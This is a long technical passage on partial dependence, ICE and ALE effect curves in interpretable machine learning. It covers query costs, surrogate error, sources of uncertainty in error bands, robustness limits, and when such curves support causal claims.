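### When each query is slow or costs money

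The number of queries matters much more when each prediction takes minutes or costs money. At one cent per prediction, the 500,000 queries for a PD curve would cost $5,000, and the 20,000 for an ALE curve would cost $200. For a pair of covariates, PD would cost $250,000 and ALE $400.

With a fixed number of queries, a PD analyst who wants more grid values has to use fewer rows. It makes sense to begin with a coarse grid and a modest sample, save every prediction, and add grid values only where the curve changes quickly. An ALE analyst can use nearly all the queries to add rows, but should choose the bins carefully because new edges require new queries. Splitting every bin in two takes n further queries, since each row already has a prediction at one edge of its new bin, while doubling a PD grid takes another K × n.

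Even ALE can take too long for a detailed engineering simulation. If one run takes ten minutes, an ALE curve from 1,000 rows would take a single computer two weeks, and a PD curve with 20 grid values would take more than four months. Fitting a surrogate to 200 runs would take less than a day and a half. The number of queries to the surrogate hardly matters, but as Palar and colleagues point out, the surrogate adds its own uncertainty and assumptions.

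For PD, the added error is easy to write down. If f is the simulation and g the surrogate, the error in the curve at x1 is

(1/n) Σ [g(x1, x_other,i) − f(x1, x_other,i)],

the surrogate's average error over the rows with x1 set to that value. Errors in opposite directions cancel, and the curve can never be further off than the surrogate's largest error at the points queried. Those points include unusual combinations of inputs, however, so a good score on typical runs is not enough.

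ALE uses the surrogate mainly near the data, but it is more sensitive to errors in slope. An error that is the same at both edges of a bin cancels out. If the surrogate is off by 1 unit in opposite directions at the two edges, the increment is wrong by 2 units, and in the worst case these errors add up across bins. A surrogate that predicts well can therefore still distort an ALE curve if it has small ripples.

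A surrogate can also let analysts use the fast tree algorithms with other black-box models. Liu and colleagues mention fitting a tree ensemble to the black-box model's predictions and applying FastPD to that ensemble. If the analyst collects those predictions only at the observed rows, nothing makes the trees match the original model in the empty regions where PD also needs values. Adding some of the artificial combinations to the training set would help, but it would require more queries. With any surrogate, the analyst should reserve some queries to compare its predictions with the original model's at a sample of the points used to compute the curve.

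## Error bands and uncertainty about the model

A surrogate is not the only source of error in an effect curve. A model fitted to another sample from the same population would give a different curve, and so would the same model averaged over different rows. Analysts often add a shaded band to show such uncertainty, but the basic definitions of PD, ICE and ALE do not say what a band should cover. Plots often confuse three kinds of spread:

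- Differences between rows, which appear as the spread of the ICE curves around their average. They are part of the model's behaviour and do not shrink as the dataset grows.
- Estimation variance, which is how much the curve of one fixed model changes with the rows used to average. It shrinks as the number of rows grows.
- Model variance, which is how much the curve changes when the analyst refits the model on new data or with new random seeds. Averaging one model's predictions over more rows does not reduce it.

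### One curve, several possible bands

In the four-row table, the ICE curves at x1 = 4 have heights of 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the PD curve has a height of 10. The standard deviation of the four heights is 5.2, which measures how much the rows differ. The standard error of their average, which measures estimation variance, is 5.2/√4 = 2.6. With 400 rows and the same standard deviation, the standard error would be 0.26.

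Neither number measures model variance. If the function x1 × x2 had been fitted to noisy outcomes, another sample would have produced a somewhat different function, and the size of that difference cannot be determined from the first function's predictions.

Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, give an extreme example. Suppose a model predicts the same value everywhere but reports a variance of 100 for every prediction. All its ICE curves coincide, so a band based on their spread has no width, although the model is highly uncertain. They note that one R package draws this kind of band, using the average of the ICE curves plus and minus their standard deviation. RHALE's band also shows variation among rows.

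A band can also mix uncertainty about a curve's height with uncertainty about its shape. If the model for the four-row table were x1 + x2, the heights at x1 = 4 would be 5, 6, 7 and 8, with a standard error of 0.65. Yet every row has a slope of 1, so the shape has no estimation error. Centring each ICE curve on its own mean removes the uncertainty about the height, and the standard error falls to zero. For x1 × x2, centring reduces the standard error at x1 = 4 from 2.6 to 0.97, and the remainder is due to the interaction.

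### Four sources of error

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compare an estimated curve with the one an analyst would get from the true function, which gives the expected outcome for any row. They imagine repeating the whole analysis many times, each time collecting data, fitting a model and drawing the curve. At any value of the plotted covariate,

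average squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

The table shows where each part comes from.

| Part | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | Systematic errors in the predictions, averaged over all rows | Systematic errors in the differences across bins, added up |
| Estimation bias | None if the rows are independent of the model | Bins that are too wide or empty |
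| Model variance | Changes in the average prediction between refits | Changes in the accumulated differences between refits |
| Estimation variance | Variance of the ICE heights, divided by the number of rows | Variance of the differences in each bin, divided by the number of rows in the bin and added up |

In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) split the error of an exact PD curve into bias and variance. Heiß and colleagues later added the errors that come from averaging over a limited number of rows and extended the analysis to ALE.

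Model bias can cancel in a PD curve. If a model predicts 2 units too high for half the rows and 2 units too low for the other half, the PD value is correct. Averaging can also reduce model variance, so the variance of the PD value is never more than the average variance of the predictions used to compute it.

The formula compares the PD estimate with the true PD curve and the ALE estimate with the true ALE curve. These true curves differ when dependent covariates interact, so a smaller error for one method does not mean it is better suited to an analyst's question.

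### Why ALE needs more rows

A PD curve averages the ICE heights of all n rows at each grid value. If those heights have variance s², the estimation variance is s²/n, so using ten times as many rows divides it by ten.

An ALE increment averages only the rows in its own bin. With K quantile bins, that is about n/K rows, and the estimation variance of the increment is

(variance of the differences in the bin) × K/n.

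With 100 bins, each increment uses 12 or 13 rows in a dataset of 1,250, and two or three in a dataset of 250.

The factor K/n applies to each increment, but the variance of the whole curve may grow more slowly. If the model is smooth, halving the bin width roughly halves each difference and so divides its variance by four. There are then twice as many increments, each averaging half as many rows, which together multiply the total by four, so the variance of the accumulated curve stays about the same. In a tree-based model, jumps do not shrink with the bins, so if a jump differs between rows, doubling the number of bins doubles the variance it adds to the curve.

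If the plotted covariate has no interactions, ALE and centred PD curves have no estimation variance, provided that no ALE bin is empty.

Heiß and colleagues checked these rates by computing curves from known formulas instead of fitted models, using between 10 and 1,000,000 rows. For a covariate with an interaction, PD's error fell roughly as 1/n, while ALE's error fell at a rate closer to K/n in small samples and closer to 1/n in large ones. For a covariate without interactions, PD's error was negligible at every sample size, while ALE's error dropped sharply once there were as many rows as bins.

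### How large the errors are in simulations

For their main experiment, Heiß and colleagues generated data from three formulas, each with two extra covariates that had no effect:

- x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2, where the covariates are normally distributed and x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9.
- 10 sin(πx1x2) + 20(x3 − ½)² + 10x4 + 5x5, a standard test formula known as Friedman1, with independent covariates.
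- A formula from physics for the interference of two waves, also with independent covariates.

They fitted two types of model: a sum of smooth curves (splines) with extra terms for pairs of covariates, and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. They tuned one version of each to predict well and deliberately made another overfit. Each dataset had 1,250 or 10,000 rows, and they repeated every combination 30 times with new data.

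They also compared three ways to choose the rows for the curve. The training method fits the model to all the rows and averages over the same rows. The validation method fits the model to 80% of the rows and averages over the other 20%. Cross-validation divides the data into five parts, fits five models that each leave out one part, computes each model's curve on the part left out of its fit, and averages the five curves.

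The table gives the variances for x1 in the Friedman1 formula, using the overfitted XGBoost model and 1,250 rows.

| Curve | Rows used | Total variance | Model variance | Estimation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Training | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.003 |
| PD | Validation | 0.112 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| PD | Cross-validation | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.003 |
| ALE | Training | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| ALE | Validation | 4.66 | 1.52 | 3.14 |
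| ALE | Cross-validation | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

The covariates are independent, so PD and ALE have the same correct curve up to a constant, and its values span about 7 units. The standard deviation of the PD curve computed from training rows is 0.3 units. For ALE it is 1.0 with training rows and 2.2 with validation rows, which is large enough to hide much of the effect's shape.

Nearly all the variance of the PD curves is model variance. When the curves are computed from training rows, a band that covered only estimation variance would be less than a fifth as wide as one that covered both estimation and model variance. Such a band would be less misleading for ALE, where estimation variance is more than half of the total.

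Tuning the model reduced the variance far more than the choice of rows did. With training rows, the tuned XGBoost model had a total variance of 0.022 for PD, about a quarter of the overfitted model's, and 0.034 for ALE, about a thirtieth. ALE's instability in the table therefore comes largely from combining many narrow bins with a model full of spurious jumps.

Some of the individual variance estimates are rough. Heiß and colleagues calculated model variance by subtracting estimation variance from total variance. For some ALE curves, their estimate of the estimation variance was larger than the total, which is impossible for the true values. They attribute this to unstable bin assignments.

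### An error that refitting does not reveal

In the formula with correlated covariates, variance was a minor part of PD's error. With 1,250 rows and the tuned XGBoost model, the PD curve for x1 computed from training rows had an average squared error of 0.281. Variance contributed 0.011 of this, and squared bias contributed the other 96%. The ALE curve had an average squared error of 0.016.

Refitted models would therefore give PD curves that agree closely with one another but are all wrong in much the same way. Their standard deviation is about 0.1, while their typical distance from the correct curve is about 0.5. With the validation method, increasing the data to 10,000 rows reduced the variance by about two-thirds but the average squared error only from 0.30 to 0.18.

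The tuned spline model had an average squared error of 0.005 for the same PD curve. It contained terms of the right form, so it probably extrapolated well to combinations of x1 and x2 that were rare in the data, whereas the predictions of boosted trees level off there. A narrow band shows that a learning method gives consistent results, but consistency is weak evidence of accuracy if the method extrapolates badly.

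### Training rows or held-out rows

Analysts disagree about which rows to use. Some prefer training rows because there are more of them. Others prefer held-out rows because the model may have overfitted the training data. Using training rows is a known mistake for some importance measures based on prediction error.

Heiß and colleagues found little evidence of such a problem for effect curves. For PD, the bias was about the same with training rows, validation rows and cross-validation, even for overfitted models. For ALE with 1,250 rows, the bias was often considerably lower with training rows than with validation rows, probably because a validation set of 250 rows leaves some bins empty.

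The result makes sense because overfitting changes the fitted function, and averaging over held-out rows does not undo that change. Held-out rows reveal overfitting when the analyst compares predictions with outcomes, but PD and ALE do not use the outcome column.

Heiß and colleagues consider training rows safe and often preferable because the sample is larger. They recommend cross-validation as a robust alternative, especially if the model may be overfitted. For well-tuned models, the average squared errors usually differed little. Their experiments covered only formulas with a few covariates and two types of model, and they have no formal theory of the cross-validated curve.

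Cross-validation also changes what the curve describes. Averaging the curves from five models cancels some of each model's peculiarities, which helps when studying the process behind the data. But a lender scores applicants with one model, and an examiner needs to see that model's peculiarities. The examiner should therefore compute the curve from that model, using as many suitable rows as possible.

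### Bands from refitting the model

Molnar and colleagues distinguish between two PD curves that need different bands. One of them, the model-PD, is the curve of a single fixed model. Its band uses the standard error of the average prediction, so it covers only estimation variance. For the four-row table at x1 = 4, the standard error of 2.6 gives a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 18.2. The interval is wide because there are only four rows.

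The learner-PD is the average curve over the models that a learning method would produce from different training samples. To estimate it, the analyst follows these steps:

1. Choose a random part of the dataset for training and keep the rest for averaging.
2. Fit the model to the training part and compute its PD curve from the other rows.
3. Repeat with new random divisions until there are m curves.
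4. Average the curves to get the learner-PD.
5. At each grid value, use the variance of the m heights to calculate the band.

The band covers both model variance and estimation variance, because both the model and the rows change from one repetition to the next.

If the m curves in the last step came from separate datasets, the variance of their average would be the variance of the heights divided by m. In practice, they all come from one dataset and share many rows, so dividing by m would make the band shrink towards zero as the analyst added refits, even without new data.

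Molnar and colleagues therefore use a correction that Nadeau and Bengio developed for measuring prediction error:

variance of the learner-PD = (1/m + n_avg/n_train) × (variance of the m heights),

where n_train is the number of rows used to fit each model and n_avg is the number used to average its predictions. With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2% of the rows, the factor in brackets rises from 0.067 to 0.65, which makes the band about three times as wide.

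The tests of the bands used a linear formula and a non-linear one, datasets of 100 and 1,000 rows, and three types of model: linear regression, single trees and random forests. A band's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains its target, which should be 95% for a 95% band. Coverage was 95% when every refit used fresh data, but between 33% and 59% with one dataset and no correction. The correction raised it to 80–95% when the training samples were drawn without replacement, and to 86–98% when they were drawn with replacement, as in the bootstrap.

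The correction is approximate because it assumes that the correlation between refits depends only on how many rows they share. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits. The bands were wide with fewer than ten refits, and using more than about 20 hardly narrowed them and worsened their coverage. The R package *xplainfi* applies the same correction to importance scores, and *xplainfi* (2026) describes the resulting coverage as better but still imperfect. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) also warns that the uncorrected variance is too small when the refits share data.

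Coverage in these tests is measured against the learning method's average curve, not the true curve. The two curves are the same only if the method has no systematic error, which an analyst can rarely check. The band therefore does not account for model bias, such as the bias that made XGBoost's PD curves consistently wrong.

Two examples show how much a band can change when it includes uncertainty about the model. Molnar and colleagues fitted a random forest to 918 patient records and plotted the predicted probability of heart disease against age, averaging over the conditional distribution as an M plot does. The curve from one forest had a bump at about age 50. After 15 refits the bump was smoother and the band wider, so they attribute part of the bump to chance in the fitting. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) has a similar plot of pupils' expected mathematics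 grades against their Portuguese grades. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model, and the band is widest for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17.

### Slopes, ALE curves and the cost of refitting

Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, put the interval around the slope of the PD curve instead of its height. They call this slope the partial marginal effect and prove that it equals the covariate's coefficient in ordinary linear regression. Bootstrapping then gives standard errors and confidence intervals for any type of model, much like those in a regression table. In an ordinary bootstrap, the standard error is the standard deviation of the refitted estimates, not divided by the number of refits, so extra refits do not shrink the interval towards zero.

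Analysts often care more about a curve's slope than its height. The bands that Molnar and colleagues describe are pointwise, meaning that each grid value has its own interval. Overlapping intervals at ages 55 and 65 do not show that the two heights are equal, because errors in the general level of the predictions may move both heights together. A researcher should calculate the difference between the two heights in each refit and report an interval for that difference. Someone examining one fixed credit-scoring model should instead calculate the difference for each applicant and use the standard error of the average difference.

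Okoli has proposed bootstrapped intervals for ALE, with a method that depends on the size of the dataset. For a small dataset, the procedure refits the model to every bootstrap sample, so the interval covers both model variance and estimation variance. For a large one, it can keep the model fixed and resample only the rows used for the curve. This takes much less computation, but the interval then covers only estimation variance.

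Refitting takes far more computation than drawing a single curve. For the heart-disease model, 15 refits and a grid of 20 ages would take about 131,000 queries, compared with 23,780 for one PD curve. Training the 15 models, and tuning each one if necessary, usually takes more computation than the queries.

Refitting also requires the training data and the learning method. An analyst who can only query a model on another company's server can estimate both the differences between rows and the estimation variance, but not the model variance.

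### Bands from models that report their own uncertainty

Some models give a measure of uncertainty with each prediction, so the analyst can draw a band without refitting the model. A Gaussian process, for example, returns a mean prediction and a variance for every row, and a covariance for every pair of rows.

Moosbauer and colleagues use these models to study hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training, such as a neural network's learning rate. Trying a new combination of settings is slow, so an optimiser fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination. A PD plot of the Gaussian process shows how the expected error changes with one setting.

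At a given value of that setting, the PD value is the average of n uncertain predictions. Its variance is

(1/n²) × Σ_i Σ_j Cov(prediction i, prediction j),

where both sums run over all n rows. The terms with i = j are the variances of the individual predictions, and the others describe how their errors move together.

An average of two predictions shows why the covariances matter. Suppose each prediction has a standard deviation of 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the average is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so its standard deviation is 0.71. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the variance is (1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1, so the standard deviation is 1. Averaging the two individual bands gives a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, which overstates the uncertainty unless the errors are perfectly correlated. With 1,000 uncorrelated predictions, the correct standard deviation would be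 0.03, but averaging the bands would still give 1.

The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to an R package, says the software adds bounds to the point prediction to give a confidence interval for partial dependence. This interval is generally too wide if the bounds come from averaging the standard deviations of the individual predictions. A relatively important covariate need not have tighter bounds, although the tutorial suggests that it must because the model uses it more. For example, in a linear regression with two independent covariates of equal spread, both coefficients have the same standard error, even if one coefficient is ten times as large as the other.

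Moosbauer and colleagues give the full covariance formula but use a simpler one in their experiments, the average of the individual variances. This average is never smaller than the correct variance, so the bands tend to be too wide. They argue that the simpler formula is less sensitive to a wrong choice of covariance function, but their evidence is unclear because their text and table are inconsistent about which formula gives more variable results.

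Sampling whole functions from the model accounts for the covariances automatically. Bayesian additive regression trees, which Goldstein and colleagues used for the depression trial, produce many plausible versions of the fitted function. The analyst can draw a PD curve for each version and plot the range of the curves.

### What these bands are good for

Such a band is useful when the data cover some regions much better than others. An optimiser, for example, tries promising settings often and neglects the rest, but PD gives all regions equal weight. In one experiment, Moosbauer and colleagues plotted a network's error against the maximum number of units in a layer. The PD curve rose although the correct curve fell, and the wide band indicated that the PD curve was unreliable.

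They then divided the settings into regions where the model's uncertainty followed a similar pattern, using a tree-like search similar to REPID's. Across 35 classification tasks and seven hyperparameters, six splits narrowed the band in the region with the best settings by an average of 31% to 52%, depending on the hyperparameter. The regional curves also scored better on a measure of reliability that penalises missed values and needlessly wide bands. In some artificial tests with heavily uneven sampling, however, this score got slightly worse.

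These bands omit estimation variance, which Molnar and colleagues show can matter a lot. They generated data from a linear formula with five independent covariates and compared 95% bands based on the model's own uncertainty with bands from 15 refits.

| Model | Rows | Coverage, model's own uncertainty | Coverage, 15 refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 200 | 66% | 95% |
| Gaussian process | 1,000 | 71% | 97% |
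| Linear regression | 200 | 34% | 95% |
| Linear regression | 1,000 | 35% | 95% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to model-based bands. A linear regression without interaction terms has parallel ICE curves, so averaging over different rows changes only the height of its PD curve, which would not affect bands for centred curves. In hyperparameter studies, the analyst can also keep estimation variance small by generating as many combinations of settings as the average needs. With a fixed table of patients or borrowers, the analyst should add the estimation variance or use refits.

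The band also depends on the model's assumptions. A Gaussian process with an unsuitable covariance function can give small variances in regions where its predictions are poor.

### Limits on how far a curve can move

Error bands describe how much a curve typically varies, whereas *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) proves worst-case limits on how far the curve can move when the data or the model changes.

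For a fixed model whose predictions lie between −B and B, a change in the data can move a PD value by at most

2B × (distance between the old and new distributions of the other covariates).

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If an analyst replaces 5% of the rows, the distance is at most 0.05. For a model that predicts probabilities, B is 1, which limits the change in the curve to 0.10. Subtracting ½ from every prediction reduces B to ½ without affecting the change in the curve, so the limit falls to 0.05.

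A curve can reach this limit. Baniecki and colleagues consider a model that predicts 1 when x1 and x2 have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For any positive x1, the PD value is the share of rows with a positive x2. If that share rises from 50% to 80%, the PD value rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although the model is the same. PD plots of one model, computed on data from two hospitals, could therefore differ because the patients differ.

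The limit for ALE depends on the model's steepest slope and on how much the conditional distributions change. It also grows with distance from the left-hand end of an uncentred curve, because errors accumulate from left to right. It does not apply to tree-based models, because their predictions jump and so have no maximum slope.

If the model changes but the data stay the same, a PD value changes by at most the largest difference between the old and new predictions. An ALE value changes by at most the largest difference between the two models' slopes, multiplied by the distance from the left-hand end of the curve. Small ripples in the predictions can therefore move an ALE curve more than a PD curve, as they can with a surrogate.

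Worst-case limits do not show whether ALE or PD curves change more in practice, and experiments have given opposite results. Baniecki and colleagues added random noise to the weights of neural networks trained on six datasets, and the ALE curves generally changed much less than the PD curves and M plots. They count this against ALE, because an explanation should change when the model changes drastically. Heiß and colleagues found that the ALE curves of overfitted boosted trees varied more between refits than their PD curves. The two experiments used different types of model and changed them in different ways, so neither supports a general ranking.

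Effect curves can also be deliberately misleading, so an auditor should compute them independently instead of relying on plots from the model's owner.

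## Whether a curve describes the model, the data or a cause

Readers can take the same effect curve to support three different claims, even if the analyst has computed it correctly and its error band is narrow. In the heart-disease model that Padmanabhan and colleagues fitted, for example, predicted risk tends to fall as the highest heart rate a patient reached rises. A reader might conclude that:

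- the model returns a lower risk when someone enters a higher heart rate;
- patients who reach a higher heart rate have coronary artery disease less often than otherwise similar patients;
- a patient who managed to raise their maximum heart rate would become less likely to have the disease.

An analyst can support the claim about the model with queries alone. The claim about patients also requires the model to predict accurately for people outside the training data. The causal claim requires assumptions about which variables influence which, and the data alone cannot confirm all of them.

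The words "otherwise similar" matter in the claim about patients. At x1 = 4 in the four-row table, the M plot's height is 16 and the PD curve's is 10. If the model is accurate, the M plot shows how the average outcome differs between groups without adjusting for their differences in x2. PD shows the difference that remains when every value of x1 has the same mix of x2 values.

### Partial dependence and back-door adjustment

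Zhao and Hastie point out that PD has the same formula as back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate causal effects without an experiment. Judea Pearl, who published the method in 1993, writes do(X1 = x1) for an intervention that sets X1 to the value x1. If a group of covariates C meets certain conditions, then

E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = E_C[ E(Y | X1 = x1, C) ],

where the outer average runs over the marginal distribution of C. The inner average is the expected outcome for cases with given values of x1 and C, which is what a good prediction model estimates. If C contains all the other covariates, replacing the inner average with f gives the definition of PD.

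PD therefore equals the average causal effect, apart from sampling error, if three conditions hold:

1. The model is accurate at the combinations of values that PD uses, including the rare ones.
2. The plotted covariate does not affect any of the other covariates.
3. The other covariates block every back-door path, a chain of causal links that connects x1 to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into x1. Such a path usually runs through a common cause of the two.

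Adding more covariates does not always help with the third condition. Suppose x4 affects both x1 and the outcome, so the analyst has to include it. Suppose also that x3 affects x1 and x4, while x5 affects x4 and the outcome. Zhao and Hastie show that including x4 alone is then not enough. Even if x3 and x5 are independent overall, they are related among cases with the same x4, which creates a new link between x1 and the outcome. The analyst would also have to include x3 or x5.

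For the data on 506 areas of Boston, Zhao and Hastie assume that air pollution does not affect the other covariates, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that those covariates block all the back-door paths. Under these assumptions, the PD curve estimates the causal effect of pollution on house prices. Curves from three types of model suggest that prices hardly respond to pollution until the concentration of nitric oxides reaches about 0.67, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to a common cause missing from the data.

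The requirement for an accurate model can also go unmet. When Zhao and Hastie plotted fuel economy against acceleration for 398 cars, the same three types of model differed in the direction of the trend, although all of them suggested a small effect. They conclude that PD plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

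### Effects that pass through another covariate

A mediator is a covariate through which the plotted covariate affects the outcome. PD keeps mediators at their observed values, so it leaves out the part of the effect that passes through them.

In the Boston data, house prices rise with an area's distance from five employment centres in a simple scatter plot, but the ICE plot for a random forest shows predicted prices falling with distance, mainly in areas very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay more to live near the centre if everything else is equal, but that central districts may have more crime, which lowers prices. If so, crime is a mediator, and the ICE and PD curves show only the direct effect of distance.

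They take the scatter plot as evidence of the total effect because the other covariates are unlikely to determine where an area is. This also requires that nothing outside the dataset influences both location and price. They acknowledge that the causal assumptions in all their real examples are their subjective judgement.

The four-row table shows why the data cannot settle such questions. Suppose the model x1 × x2 is correct at every combination, and someone raises x1 from 2 to 4 in every case. If x2 influences x1, x2 does not change and the average outcome rises by 5, as the PD curve shows. If instead x1 determines x2, so that the two are always equal, x2 also rises to 4 and the outcome rises by 12, from 4 to 16, as the M plot shows. The four rows are the same either way, so only outside knowledge can determine which answer is right.

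When x2 mediates the effect of x1 on the outcome, and x1 and the outcome have no common causes, the influence of x2 that the M plot includes is part of x1's total effect.

### Whether ICE and ALE have a causal reading

An ICE curve can be read causally under the same three conditions as PD. It then shows the average effect among cases that match the row on the other covariates, though individual cases may respond differently. If some covariates are mediators, Zhao and Hastie recommend ICE for showing the direct effect at many levels of the mediators.

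In the depression trial, the PD and ICE curves for treatment can support causal claims to the extent that the model is accurate. The trial assigned treatments at random, so the two groups had no systematic differences, and covariates such as age and medical history could not be results of the treatment. The same model's curve for income would not have this support, because the trial did not assign incomes at random.

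ALE has a more limited causal reading. If the conditions for PD hold, the slope of the ALE curve at z is the average effect of a small change in x1 among cases where x1 is already z. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the slope this kind of causal interpretation in *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons*, under an assumption about unobserved variables.

The ALE curve is harder to interpret causally when the model has interactions. In the four-row table, it rises by 7 between x1 = 2 and x1 = 4, which matches neither of the possible average effects, 5 and 12. Without interactions, ALE has the same causal interpretation as PD. Like PD, ALE holds the other covariates fixed in each comparison, so it misses effects that pass through mediators.

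### Causal dependence plots

An analyst who knows how the covariates influence one another can use that knowledge in the plot. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, use a causal model of the covariates to decide how the others respond when the plotted one changes. The procedure is as follows:

1. State which covariates affect which others, and by what formulas.
2. For each row and each grid value, calculate what the other covariates would have been if someone had set the plotted covariate to that value. Keep the row's own deviations from the formulas.
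3. Query the black-box model at the resulting rows.
4. Average the predictions at each grid value.

Their main example is an invented relationship between parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise,
S = F − P² + noise.

Income (P) lowers salaries directly but raises them through school funding. Increasing P from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of +2, so the total effect is +1. A PD plot of a perfect model would show only the direct effect of −1.

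Consider a row with P = 1 and F = 2.1, which is 0.1 above the formula's value for funding. If P had been 0.5, funding would have been 2 × 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.35. For a perfect model, the predictions are:

| Change to the row | P | F | Prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.1 | 1.10 | – |
| Income only, as in ICE and PD | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.85 | +0.75 |
| Income, with funding responding | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
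| Funding only, as if income had changed | 1 | 0.35 | −0.65 | −1.75 |

Averaging over rows gives one curve each for the direct, total and indirect effects. Loftus and colleagues prove that the direct-effect curve is always identical to the PD curve, and that the individual curves averaged to produce it are identical to the ICE curves. This gives PD a causal meaning for any model, but the effect is on the model's prediction, not on the real outcome.

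The difference between the two matters when the model is imperfect. A random forest fitted to data from the salary formulas has a PD curve that rises with income, although the true direct effect is negative. The total dependence curve rises more steeply and is closer to the true total effect. Loftus and colleagues note that someone who saw only the PD plot might conclude that income hardly matters, especially at values of P below 1. ALE and SHAP plots show the same weak dependence.

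A correct causal model does not fix the errors of a bad prediction model. In another simulation, the true total effect of X depends on X² and X⁶, but the total dependence curve of a linear regression looks cubic because the mediator depends on X³. The curve correctly describes how the regression's predictions would respond to changes in X, but it would mislead anyone studying the real outcome.

Causal dependence plots can also show the effect of a variable that the predictive model does not use, if the causal model includes it. An auditor could examine how a protected characteristic affects a credit score through the covariates it influences. PD cannot do this because the predictive model's inputs have no column for that characteristic to overwrite. Loftus and colleagues add that PD may hide the full extent of discrimination because it shows only direct dependence.

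The main objection is that analysts rarely know the causal model. Loftus and colleagues accept that it can be a strong assumption to treat the model as fully known. They suggest drawing the curves under several candidate models, for instance with and without an effect of income on school funding, and showing the range. They also tried learning the causal graph from data on breast tumours, but the algorithm could not determine the direction of the link between cell size and cell shape. The range of curves reflects this kind of uncertainty, but only across the candidate models the analyst thought to include.

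They argue that this is only a small extra limitation, because a PD plot also relies on a dataset that may differ from the real process. That understates the difference, since a causal model adds assumptions about causal direction that a dataset does not contain. But an analyst who uses PD to predict the result of an intervention has to make such assumptions too, and the plot does not show them.

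### Estimating the curve without a prediction model

A researcher who wants to learn about the population may not care about any particular model, but the PD curve can depend heavily on which model is used. Parr and Wilson (2020), in *Technical Report*, fitted four types of model to 10,000 New York apartment listings, and the PD curves for the number of bathrooms differed starkly.

Their alternative, StratPD, works with the observed outcomes instead of predictions:

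1. Fit a decision tree to the outcome using every covariate except x1. Each leaf then contains rows with similar values of the other covariates.
2. Within each leaf, sort the rows by x1 and calculate how fast the average outcome changes between neighbouring values.
3. At each value of x1, average the slopes from all leaves that have an interval covering it.
4. Add up the average slopes from left to right.

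The tree only groups the rows. Parr and Wilson call the method a "model-free" ALE because it also accumulates local slopes. A related procedure, CatStratPD, handles categories by comparing their average outcomes within each leaf.

A test of CatStratPD, the categorical version, used 2,000 simulated people. Half were women, half of the women were pregnant, and pregnancy added exactly 40 pounds to body weight. CatStratPD estimated the effect at 40 pounds, while PD, ALE and SHAP, applied to a random forest with an R² of 0.999, all gave 30. PD and ALE both require the forest's predictions for pregnant men, because ALE behaves like PD when a covariate has only two values. CatStratPD compares pregnant women with similar women who are not pregnant.

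This test suits the method well, because the outcome has no noise and the data contain many close matches. The results are less reliable when matches are poor. If the leaves are too large, the other covariates still vary within them, and with a single leaf the result is the raw relationship between x1 and the outcome. If the leaves are too small, x1 may not vary within them, and the method ignores the rows in those leaves. When two covariates are nearly identical, matching on one also fixes the other, so both curves can be flat. Parr and Wilson found that using the leaves of a random forest reduces this problem.

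The method cannot show interactions and, in this version, handles only numerical outcomes. Because it uses no predictions, it cannot show how age affects the predictions of a lender's model. The assumptions needed for a causal claim still apply, since matching on the recorded covariates does not adjust for unrecorded common causes and holds mediators fixed.

### How recent studies read their curves

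In their clinical tutorial, Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against PD "when you need causal answers". Yet their guide to choosing a method recommends PD and ICE for showing how "changing one variable" affects predicted risk. The word "predicted" makes this correct as a claim about the model, but a clinician could easily read it as advice about what to change in a patient.

In one of their own curves, predicted risk rises steeply when an exercise electrocardiogram shows more than 2 mm of ST-segment depression, a sign that the heart muscle is short of blood. Coronary artery disease can cause this sign, so altering the reading would not remove the disease. Zhao and Hastie give a simpler example of mistaking an effect for a cause. A teacher can use grades to estimate how long students studied, but giving a student extra points will not change how long that student studied.

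The tutorial's design supports claims only about the fitted forest. The tutorial uses no held-out test data because its aim is to demonstrate the methods. It notes that the curves' agreement with cardiology does not amount to clinical validity.

Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026), in *TWICE*, have a stronger basis for claims about a population. They fitted boosted trees to about 3.4 million yearly records of Portuguese workers from 2012 to 2019. On held-out firms, the model had an R² of 0.49, compared with about 0.41 for the best linear regression. They describe their PD plots as summaries of predicted wages, "not causal effects". Their plots fix the other covariates at typical values instead of averaging over the rows, so each curve shows the model's predictions for only one combination of those covariates.

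Larger firms usually pay more, but the PD curves for firm size are flat or fall slightly. Bakirov and colleagues conclude that the pay advantage largely reflects the kinds of workers large firms employ and how productive the firms are. The curves support the narrower claim that size adds little to the predicted wage once those covariates are fixed, but they do not show that wages would stay the same if a firm grew. If growth makes a firm more productive, productivity is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect of growth on wages.

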